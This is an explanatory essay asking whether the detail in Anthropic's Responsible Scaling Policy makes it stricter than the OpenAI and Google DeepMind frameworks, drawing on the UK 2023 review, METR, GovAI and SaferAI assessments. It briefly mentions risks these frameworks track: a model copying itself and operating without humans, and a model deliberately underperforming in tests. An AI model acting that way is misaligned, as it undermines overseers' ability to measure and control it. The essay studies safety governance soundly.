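# Does the detail of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy make it stricter than rival frameworks?

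## What are these frameworks, and what would make one stricter than another?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no such figure, but lists existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples. The dangers these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

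METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published one by December 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each have a framework, and Anthropic's has the reputation of being the most detailed. Length no longer explains that reputation, because Anthropic's current text is 21 pages, including the change log, and the other two are about as long. If Anthropic's policy is stricter, it must be because its wording is more exact and exact wording binds a company.

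| Framework | First published | Current version | Names of its thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | 19 September 2023 | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Capability thresholds, each named after its subject |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023, as a beta | 2, 15 April 2025 | High and Critical |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) | 17 May 2024 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels and, below them, Tracked Capability Levels |

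OpenAI's starting date comes from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind lists its four editions on a web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026. The OpenAI row will probably go out of date first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was working on a new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face*.

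Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles its legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May. It published a Frontier Governance Framework on how its practices align with Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### The if-then form

In the basic design, a company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further.

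To write such a promise, a company first works out a threat model, meaning a plausible route from something an AI model can do to mass harm. It then writes a capability threshold, which describes the point on that route where the model's help would make a real difference. A typical threshold describes a model that gives a novice real help in making a known biological weapon.

The tests come next. Testers have to try hard to draw out the model's abilities, because a half-hearted attempt will miss some that a determined attacker would find. They also have to leave a margin, since a model can improve between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets this margin with an "alert threshold", which a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

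Comparing a test result with a threshold takes judgment. The threshold is a written statement about the world, while the result is a set of scores and expert opinions, so somebody has to decide whether those scores and opinions show that the threshold has been met. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company tested a model called Astra in the summer of 2026, it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. That finding left open whether Astra had met the threshold, so OpenAI had to choose how to treat the result.

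If the model falls short of the threshold, work continues. If it reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of the model. Some of these protect the model's weights (the file of learned numbers needed to run a copy), and others, such as filters and monitoring, limit what users can get out of the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the company waits or stops. Under OpenAI's two thresholds, a High model needs safeguards before it is released to users, while a Critical model needs them even during development.

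Anthropic has loosened this link since version 3.0 of its policy. Some of the actions it once committed to take at a threshold are now recommendations for the whole industry. For each threshold, the current text lists the company's own plans in one column and the industry recommendations in another, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

At all three companies, insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", a phrase too vague to show who decides.

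The company therefore has discretion, meaning room to use its own judgment, in deciding both whether the model has the ability and whether the safeguards are good enough. Exact wording elsewhere in the document, such as on reporting schedules, does not reduce that discretion.

### Four properties that comparisons merge

People who call one framework stronger than another may have any of four properties in mind.

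One is coverage, or whether a topic appears at all. METR checked three policies (Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0) for nine elements, among them capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and found all nine in each. A difference in coverage can also matter little. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation and Anthropic has none, but Google DeepMind labels its threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially.

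Specificity is how exactly the wording fixes what the company does, when, by whom and to what standard. It is easy to confuse with demand, which is how much the company has to do. Anthropic now promises to share each unredacted Risk Report, its recurring published assessment of the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees. That promise is exact and firm, but it requires very little of the company. OpenAI's instruction to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards takes up a line or two in a table, but could require a great deal.

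Frameworks also differ in binding force, which is the extent to which a company cannot depart from the text without a visible breach and adverse consequences. From here on, "strictness" means demand and binding force together. A framework is not strict if the company can drop its demanding measures at will, or if it binds the company only to trivial duties.

"The Concept of Legalization" (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik, Slaughter and Snidal, 2000), a paper on international agreements, offers a scheme from political science that helps to analyse binding force. It describes how law-like an agreement is along three dimensions. Obligation is whether the parties are bound by a rule or merely hope to follow it. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rule. Each is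 a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. A treaty can be legally binding yet too vague for anyone to prove a violation, and an engineering standard can specify everything to the millimetre even though nobody is obliged to follow it.

The scheme needs two adjustments before it fits a company policy. Obligation originally meant legal obligation, but a voluntary framework creates no legal obligation by itself, so here the term can only mean how firmly the company words its promise ("will" rather than "aim to"). The scheme also omits how much an agreement demands, so an agreement could score high on all three dimensions and still require almost nothing.

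Two invented clauses show how a commitment can rate high on one dimension and low on another. Company A writes, "We aim to test every 90 days." Company B writes, "We will not deploy until risk is acceptable."

Suppose A goes 130 days without a test. Anyone who knows the dates can work out that A is 40 days late. But A said only that it aimed to test on that schedule, so it has missed a target without breaking a promise.

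Suppose B discovers that one determined attacker in twenty gets past its filters, and deploys anyway. B would openly break its promise only if it announced that the risk was unacceptable and then released the model, and no company is going to do that. B will call one in twenty acceptable, and a critic who disagrees can't point to a line in the text that B violated. The clause still has a small effect, because someone at B has to take responsibility for calling the risk acceptable, and a worried employee can ask them why.

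Neither clause is plainly stricter. A's is easier to check, B's concerns something far more important, and there is no set way to weigh the three dimensions against each other. Small edits to the clauses show what each dimension contributes. If A changed "aim to" to "will", a late test would be a real breach, but A could still release whatever it liked as long as it tested on time. If B added that an outside laboratory decides what is acceptable and that B cannot overrule it, the wording would be no more exact, but delegation would remove B's discretion, which people usually expect precision to do.

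The real documents contain clauses similar to both of these. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) by 1 January 2027. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. This goal is precise, but it belongs to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, and the policy describes Roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026, almost three months early. A company can evidently meet an optional goal, although Anthropic both set this one and judged that it had met it.

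B resembles OpenAI's rule against deploying a High model until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" and Google DeepMind's rule that the remaining risk must be "acceptable". Both rules are mandatory, but whether a company has met its rule depends on a term it interprets for itself.

### Does detail bind a company or describe its judgment?

One view is that a detailed framework constrains a company more than a vague one, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with an exact promise, and the company will keep the promise to avoid criticism or worse. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on version 2 of that document, argues that the sections on safeguards mostly leave out the level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness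 Framework* (2025) had presented the same version as an improvement on this point, with "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. Both assume that a better-specified duty is a stronger one. Anthropic also relies on a version of this idea when it calls its published Roadmap goals a "forcing function" that gets resources for work which might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

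Williams and Freund wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* in their own names for GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They argue that this raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate protections, because doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators. Their argument is good support for the power of a public promise but weaker support for the power of detail. The pledge relied on the word "acceptable", which puts it much closer to company B than to company A, and its weight seems to have come from its firmness.

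The rival view is that detail only elaborates on decisions the company still makes itself, however long the policy is. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so for now it will be, in Williams and Freund's phrase, "grading its own homework". The policy itself lists "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" among the duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic does commission outside reviews, but a reviewer who publishes an opinion has no power to decide, which delegation in the political scientists' sense requires.

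Williams and Freund also report an argument from Anthropic that counts against the first view. Under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. If that is right, attaching more demanding requirements to a loosely defined threshold could make a company less honest about whether a model has reached it.

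Detail can also commit a company to the wrong measures. Anthropic now regards fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what a developer would have to argue convincingly about the risk. That is a reasonable position in what lawyers know as the dispute over rules and standards, because a list of controls can become outdated within a year. A duty to make a strong argument still applies as the technology changes and may well demand more, but somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong.

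Detail therefore makes a framework stricter only if it is part of a commitment rather than an aspiration and governs a decision the company might be tempted to get wrong, such as whether safeguards suffice. Someone must also have access to the facts needed to check compliance. Outsiders can check how many months pass between Anthropic's Risk Reports, but only people inside the company can check whether 200 employees received the full text.

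A strict commitment must also still be in force when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's board can change the policy as long as the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect and logs the differences. The log already lists nine editions. This procedure lets outsiders see a commitment change but gives them no way to prevent it.

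## How did Anthropic's policy compare with the UK government's 2023 safety guidance?

Anthropic's policy was about six weeks old when outside reviewers scored it alongside the safety policies other companies had described to the UK government. In September 2023, ahead of an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government had asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies. Six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published their answers on 27 October. The government published its own list of safety practices the same day, and the reviewers used that list as their scoring criteria.

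### What the government recommended

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists 42 practices in nine categories. Eight practices concern security, seven concern what the government called responsible capability scaling, and six concern misuse. Model evaluations, safety research and training data have four each. The other nine practices cover information sharing, vulnerability reporting, and ways to identify AI-generated material.

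The government did not require any of this. It described the list as a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and left them to judge which practices applied to their models. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a government press release from the same day, said that best practices for frontier AI had "not yet been established".

Responsible capability scaling means managing the risks of AI models as they become more capable, and it is the category that corresponds to a frontier safety framework. Its seven practices ask a company to:

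1. Assess a new model's risks before developing or deploying it, and keep monitoring afterwards.
2. Set risk thresholds in advance, to limit how much risk it will accept.
3. Commit in advance to specific extra safeguards at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains.
4. Fit the safeguards to each stage, from training through internal use to public release.
5. Prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are ready.
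6. Share details of its risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability, and let outsiders verify that it follows its policy.

Under the third practice, a company promises to stop unless certain safeguards are in place. The fifth prepares the company to keep that promise, for example by warning customers that they might lose access.

The UK government was most demanding about thresholds, which it wanted companies to define by specific, testable observations so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. Such thresholds would remove much of a company's discretion. But the government conceded that the science of evaluation was too young for a fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably, so it left room for expert forecasts and unexpected findings.

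### The scores

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published their rapid review through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. The fifteen assessors included AI safety researchers, regulation experts and forecasters. They gave a company 2 points for each practice its policy met, 1 if it "maybe" met the practice and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

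| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Where it mainly lost points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | Reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | Security of model weights, and misuse |

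The points column converts the reviewers' rounded percentages back into whole points.

Anthropic did badly on training data because it seems to have misread the question as being about its users' data, so it left out how it collects and audits the data it trains on. That category is worth 8 points, and Anthropic lost 15 in total, so the misreading could account for about half of the points it lost. Anthropic did particularly well on scaling, where it was the only company with a published policy.

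OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not yet have frameworks. OpenAI (2023) told the government that it was still developing its Preparedness Framework, which the reviewers call by its earlier name, the Risk-Informed Development Policy. OpenAI already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved the deployment of models above a certain capability level, and the board had reviewed GPT-4. But the reviewers noted that OpenAI had not clarified whether its framework would include thresholds set in advance, extra safeguards at each threshold, or preparations to pause. They also rated its security slightly below that of other companies.

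Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) has more on existing procedures. It describes a standard ethics and safety assessment for models that may pose risks, and a council of senior leaders that recommends whether a project should continue. The company was also exploring a scheme that would sort future models into risk categories before training, with a margin for error and recommended safeguards for each category. The scheme resembles a frontier safety framework, but Google DeepMind had not committed to using it.

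### Did Anthropic lead because it published first?

Anthropic finished seven points ahead of OpenAI and six ahead of Google DeepMind. The scaling category is worth 14 points, so it could account for all of either lead. With full marks in that category, OpenAI would have at least matched Anthropic's total if its actual scaling score was seven or less, and Google DeepMind would have done so if its score was eight or less.

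According to the review, both companies "mainly" lost points on scaling, but its text doesn't include scores for each category. OpenAI lost 22 points overall. If "mainly" means more than half, at least 12 of those were on scaling, and full marks there would have raised its score to at least 74 points, or 88%. Google DeepMind, which lost 21 points, would also have reached at least 74. Both would then have overtaken Anthropic. If "mainly" only means more than in any other category, each company could have lost as few as four points on scaling, in which case Anthropic would have stayed ahead.

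Full marks are a generous assumption. A more realistic test is to count only the three practices OpenAI had left unclear, which were thresholds, safeguards at each threshold and preparations to pause. These are three of the seven scaling practices, so they carry six points. If OpenAI scored zero on all three, a published framework that met them would have raised its total from 62 to 68, one point below Anthropic's.

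Most of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI probably came from publishing first. The same is probably true of its lead over Google DeepMind, although the review gives less detail about which scaling practices that company lost points on. OpenAI's framework came out about seven weeks after the government's list, and Google DeepMind's nearly seven months after. However, Anthropic could have gained up to eight points with a proper answer on training data, which would have widened its lead again.

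Publishing first did give Anthropic some advantage. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer on this category, highlights a commitment to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever its safety procedures fall behind. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind made a comparable promise in its answers. But the review compared a finished framework with two unfinished ones, so it can't show that Anthropic's was the strictest of the three, or that its detail made it stricter.

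### What the scores measure

The assessors scored how clearly each policy matched the government's list. A company would get two points for fully describing a practice, whether or not it followed through, but might get one or none for a practice it followed and described in only half a sentence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that Amazon's answer was short and less detailed than the others, and Amazon scored 58%. Citing these scores as evidence that detail makes a policy strict would be circular, because the scoring rewarded detail.

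The scoring also counts every practice equally. A company earned two points for preparing to pause a dangerous training run and the same for exploring databases of AI-generated content. The government had said that its list was not in order of importance, but that doesn't mean all the items are equally important. Someone who cares mainly about catastrophic risk would give the scaling category far more than a sixth of the marks.

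The "maybe" score is a separate problem, because a single point can mean either that a company does half of what the practice describes or that the assessors couldn't tell what it does. A company that scores "maybe" on all 42 practices gets 50%, the same as one that fully meets 21 and fails the other 21. The scale also makes the gaps between companies look more certain than they are. Moving OpenAI from "maybe" to "meets" on seven practices would have erased its deficit.

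Some of the practices were too easy to meet. All six companies met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and the reviewers suggested that its wording might be too broad or vague. None met the practices of inviting outsiders to assess their training data or preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. Those two describe specific actions, so an assessor can more easily tell that a company has not promised them. But companies' reluctance may matter as much as the wording, because almost any AI company does some safety research and few want to show outsiders their data.

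The companies may not have known exactly what they would be marked on, either. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company sent the government its answers in a letter dated 5 October, three weeks before the list became public. The government showed the companies the list before publishing it, but Anthropic may have written its answers before seeing it. Companies may therefore have lost some points, perhaps including Anthropic's on training data, because they misunderstood the question.

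### A harsher verdict on the same answers

On the reviewers' grading scale, Anthropic scored a B, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored a C. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, would have given all six companies an F. He wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* that "none are close to adequate, but some are importantly better than others".

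The F follows from a premise that many people reject. Soares thinks any technical work toward smarter-than-human AI carries an unacceptable risk, so no policy for doing that work carefully could pass. His ranking is still useful to people who reject that premise. He put Anthropic first, OpenAI close behind, and Google DeepMind well below them. He preferred Anthropic's policy because the company seemed to take ASL-4 more seriously. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are Anthropic's numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models, and in 2023 the company had only sketched the fourth.

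Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the same essay, rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal. He and Soares agreed that the comparison would mostly depend on OpenAI's framework, which nobody outside the company had yet seen. Both ranked OpenAI much higher than the Cambridge review, which placed it fourth. This is partly because Gray gave OpenAI credit for admitting that current methods of controlling AI will not work on systems much smarter than people, an admission that earns few points under the government's list. As MIRI notes, the Cambridge reviewers assessed only whether the policies fitted that list, not whether they were good.

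Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from written policies alone. He asked whether it matters that one company pays up to $15,000 to people who report flaws and another pays up to $20,000. He and Soares wanted to judge the companies by their track records, and Soares proposed that panels of independent actuaries estimate the risk each company creates.

### A closer look at the scaling practices

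No later review seems to have scored all three companies against the government's list once OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks. Later graded comparisons used other criteria. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues at IAPS, an AI policy think tank, returned to the list in *Responsible Scaling*, but they examined only Anthropic's policy, in more detail than the Cambridge review did. The government had divided its scaling practices into 27 smaller recommendations, and they compared Anthropic's original policy with seven that they considered essential, without giving scores.

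"Responsible Scaling: Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy" says other companies should copy Anthropic's commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready. It also praises the requirement that Anthropic keep reducing a risk until it falls below a set threshold, since a weaker policy might only require the company to complete certain steps.

The IAPS researchers found that Anthropic's policy involved outsiders too little. It mentioned talking to governments about risk in only one situation, in which a bad actor was scaling up its AI so fast that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic wanted to suspend its own restrictions. Anthropic also left external verification until ASL-4, while the researchers wanted outsiders to check test results starting at ASL-3.

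The researchers objected mainly to the thresholds. Anthropic had suggested that a model would reach ASL-4 for misuse when the risk from AI in some field, such as biological weapons, equalled the risk that existed without AI. They cite an estimate that puts the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 per year. In other industries, the highest risk that regulators and trade bodies tolerate for an event that kills at least 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. By these figures, Anthropic's threshold was 100 times more permissive than the loosest of the others. And because estimates of the existing risk vary, a company could pick the one that suited it. Two observers with the same test results might then disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold, the kind of disagreement the government had hoped to avoid.

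Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended a threshold stated as an absolute annual risk, though they called their own numbers very tentative. Such a threshold would fix the baseline problem, but Anthropic would still have to estimate the risk, because no test of a model produces an annual probability of catastrophe.

Anthropic did set an exact test for at least one threshold. A model reached the ASL-3 threshold for copying itself and operating without human help if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. Anyone with the results could check whether a model had reached the threshold. But the IAPS researchers found it hard to say what level of danger to society the threshold corresponded to, so it was unclear whether Anthropic had set it in the right place.

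## What do METR's review and later graded comparisons of the texts find?

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, which gave reviewers three finished texts to compare for the first time. METR compared them that August in the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it updated in November. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies. The review lists the elements that the policies share, quotes the relevant passages, and shows in a table which policies contain each element, but it does not grade them. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, has since graded all twelve texts and put Anthropic one percentage point ahead of OpenAI and fourteen ahead of Google DeepMind.

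### Why a count of elements ends in a tie

METR's nine elements are:

1. Capability thresholds
2. Security for model weights
3. Safeguards on deployed models
4. Conditions for halting deployment
5. Conditions for halting development
6. Evaluations that draw out a model's full abilities
7. A timetable for evaluations
8. Accountability
9. A process for updating the policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie on all nine with Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates.

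The tie is weak evidence about strictness, because METR records only whether an element is present, and some elements are easier to satisfy than others. METR defines the two halting elements as "commitments", but a company can satisfy the elements on accountability, updating and full evaluations just by stating an intention.

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the SaferAI study, scored nearly the same thing as METR's development element. They asked whether each company had a policy of putting development on hold until its safeguards were good enough. All eight companies below have METR's tick for halting development:

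| Company | SaferAI's score for its policy on halting development |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | 50% |
| G42, Magic, Microsoft, NVIDIA | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% |

Google DeepMind's clause scored 10% on SaferAI's scale, which means that the text barely acknowledges the issue. The same tick therefore covers this clause and three others that scored 50%.

SaferAI's finer scale has a similar problem, because the same score can hide a difference in how firmly companies bind themselves. OpenAI scored 50% for a text that requires it to halt. Elon Musk's company xAI also scored 50%, although METR gives it no tick for halting development. Stelling and colleagues describe xAI's commitment as heavily hedged, because it says only that xAI "may" shut a system down.

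METR isn't trying to rank the companies. On its *Published company policies* page, it offers to help companies that are exploring such policies and warns that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance. In its review, METR points out that some of the policies differ substantially.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that surface similarities between frameworks can mislead because companies' thresholds are often impossible to compare or audit. A company can therefore defend whatever release schedule it has chosen and still claim that its commitments resemble its competitors'.

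### The GovAI rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading the quality of a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria. The paper came from GovAI, the research centre that later published Williams and Freund on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risks stay acceptable? |
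| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty, for example with safety margins? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the staff responsible have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
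| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties review the framework and audit its use? |

An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. The rubric also lists 21 indicators to help graders apply the criteria.

Specificity falls mainly under transparency, whose indicators include clarity and comprehensiveness. Alaga and colleagues argue that two people can interpret an imprecise commitment differently. A comprehensive framework would let another organisation carry it out from the text alone. But Alaga and colleagues also want commitments to be "as short as possible", so a company gains nothing from length alone.

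Specificity has a small role in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues. Transparency is one of seven criteria, and they advise against combining the marks into one overall grade. A company that described useless safeguards in perfect detail could earn an A for transparency and an F for credibility. The credibility grade also doesn't depend on industry norms, and Alaga and colleagues accept that the ideal framework might forbid training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

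The rubric is harder to use as a measure of strictness because it scores feasibility, so a less demanding policy can get a better mark. For example, a promise to publish a report could score higher on this criterion than a pledge to stop development, because it is easier to keep. The rubric sensibly includes feasibility because a company might rely on a safeguard that it later finds it can't build.

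The paper grades only five hypothetical frameworks, so it doesn't rank Anthropic against other companies. For grading real frameworks, it suggests surveying independent experts, ideally more than twenty, or running a Delphi study, in which experts discuss their reasons and can then revise their grades. It also suggests audits with access to confidential information. An audit would suit the adherence criteria best, since a published policy is poor evidence of whether safety staff can resist pressure from the product team.

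### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, which they took from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** is about finding out what could go wrong.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** is about how much risk a company will accept and what thresholds follow from that.
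- **Risk treatment** covers safeguards, testing and monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything. They looked only at the frameworks, so a company got no credit for good practices it described elsewhere.

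| Group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the highest-scoring of the twelve companies on each criterion. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

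Anthropic did best on governance. It was the only company with a dedicated executive for this work, the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the only one with a clear oversight body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also scored 90% for protecting staff who raise concerns, partly because it had promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from speaking publicly about safety. OpenAI did better on two other parts of governance, scoring 90% for both its Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee, against Anthropic's 10% and 25%.

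OpenAI led on risk identification and risk analysis. It broke the danger of losing control of an AI system into more specific risks, such as a model copying itself or deliberately underperforming in tests, and it explained how it chose which risks to track. It also scored 75% to Anthropic's 50% on how clearly it stated what its safeguards against misuse had to achieve. Anthropic had defined this for ASL-3 but not for ASL-4.

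Google DeepMind had the lowest overall score of the three companies but was the most exact about the security its models need. For protecting model weights, it used levels defined by RAND, a research institute, and explained why each threshold needed the level it did. That earned it 75% for describing the security it required and 50% for putting it in measurable terms. Anthropic scored 50% and 10% on the same criteria, and OpenAI scored 10% and 0%.

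### How large is Anthropic's lead?

Anthropic scored 66 points below full marks and one point above OpenAI. Full marks are an extreme standard. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and on some of them, such as stating the maximum acceptable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, no company scored above zero. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because at least one company has already published each commitment behind it. Anthropic scored 20 points below that ceiling and OpenAI scored 21 below.

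Even the ceiling may be too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that the authors count as leading in model capabilities, and such a company may face less pressure to carry out what it has written. G42 placed third overall, with 24%, and SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

Ordinary disagreement between graders could also produce a one-point lead. The authors acknowledge that the line between a 25% answer and a 50% answer isn't always sharp. An earlier edition of the study gave Anthropic 35%, so the revision changed its score by one point, as much as its remaining lead.

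One criterion that Anthropic's lead depends on is how often a company tests its models. Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company that set both a fixed time interval and an amount of extra computing power after which it would test again. OpenAI scored 0% and Google DeepMind 10%. Under the study's published weights, the criterion counts for 1.25% of the total score, so it gave Anthropic a 1.25-point advantage over OpenAI. Without that advantage, OpenAI would have been very slightly ahead.

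A few other criteria matter about as much. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gave Anthropic about a 1.9-point advantage, and OpenAI regained 1.6 points for its board committee. But the testing schedule is the study's best example of precise wording earning marks. Like the invented Company A's promise to test every 90 days, it is easy to check but doesn't restrict what the company may release.

Governance as a whole affects the results even more. On the other three groups, OpenAI averages about 33%, Anthropic 29% and Google DeepMind 23%. Governance also accounts for about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind. Changing a few scores would not erase that lead, but most of it reflects how fully Anthropic described its decision-makers and the people who check on them.

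### Does the scoring reward detail as such?

A single sentence can earn a tick in METR's table, so extra detail makes no difference there. Detail counts for a little in the GovAI rubric and is built into SaferAI's scale, where a criterion gets 25% for "limited information", 75% for "substantial detail" and 90% for comprehensive detail. A company can therefore raise its SaferAI score by explaining more. The Cambridge reviewers who scored the companies' answers to the UK government in 2023 similarly rewarded full descriptions.

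Amazon scored highest for security measures, at 74%, after describing its systems over nearly three pages and naming particular encryption standards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. These scores don't show that Amazon's models are harder to steal, but an auditor could check whether Amazon uses the encryption it named, which would be impossible if it had promised only "appropriate" security.

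SaferAI also marks texts down for discretionary wording, so detail is not enough by itself. Google DeepMind lost marks for becoming both less precise and less firm when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 during the study. In version 2.0, one threshold described a model that could substantially speed up AI progress, for example by doubling the rate seen between 2020 and 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also promised in version 2.0 that it "will" update the written argument for a model's safety as it learns more, but in version 3.0 it "may" do so "if deemed necessary". It lost more marks for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

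On some criteria, a company can also earn marks for third-party auditing even if its public promises are loose. The SaferAI score therefore mixes precision, obligation and some delegation, the three dimensions of binding force in the political scientists' scheme, so two companies can get the same total with very different combinations of the three.

The score is much worse at measuring how demanding a framework is. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that it had set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A promise to halt development is one of the most demanding a company can make, but the criterion covering it carries only 3.25% of the total weight, less than three times the weight of the criterion on the testing schedule.

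The authors also take promises at face value. xAI scored 75% for reporting its risks publicly, even though it had released Grok 4 without a safety report, despite its framework's commitment to share evaluation results.

Stelling and colleagues have a reasonable argument for rewarding detail anyway. One purpose of a framework is to settle what a company will do before a risk appears, so that employees, regulators and the public can examine the plan. They can't examine details that the company leaves out. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company with good internal practices and a short document will score badly, but they think companies should publish the practices that the criteria cover.

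How much weight to give the scores depends on what a framework is for. Some vagueness is sensible if the framework mainly helps a company learn to manage unfamiliar risks, because the company may need to change its methods, but vagueness is a serious fault if outsiders are supposed to use the framework to hold the company to account. Stelling and colleagues found that current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability.

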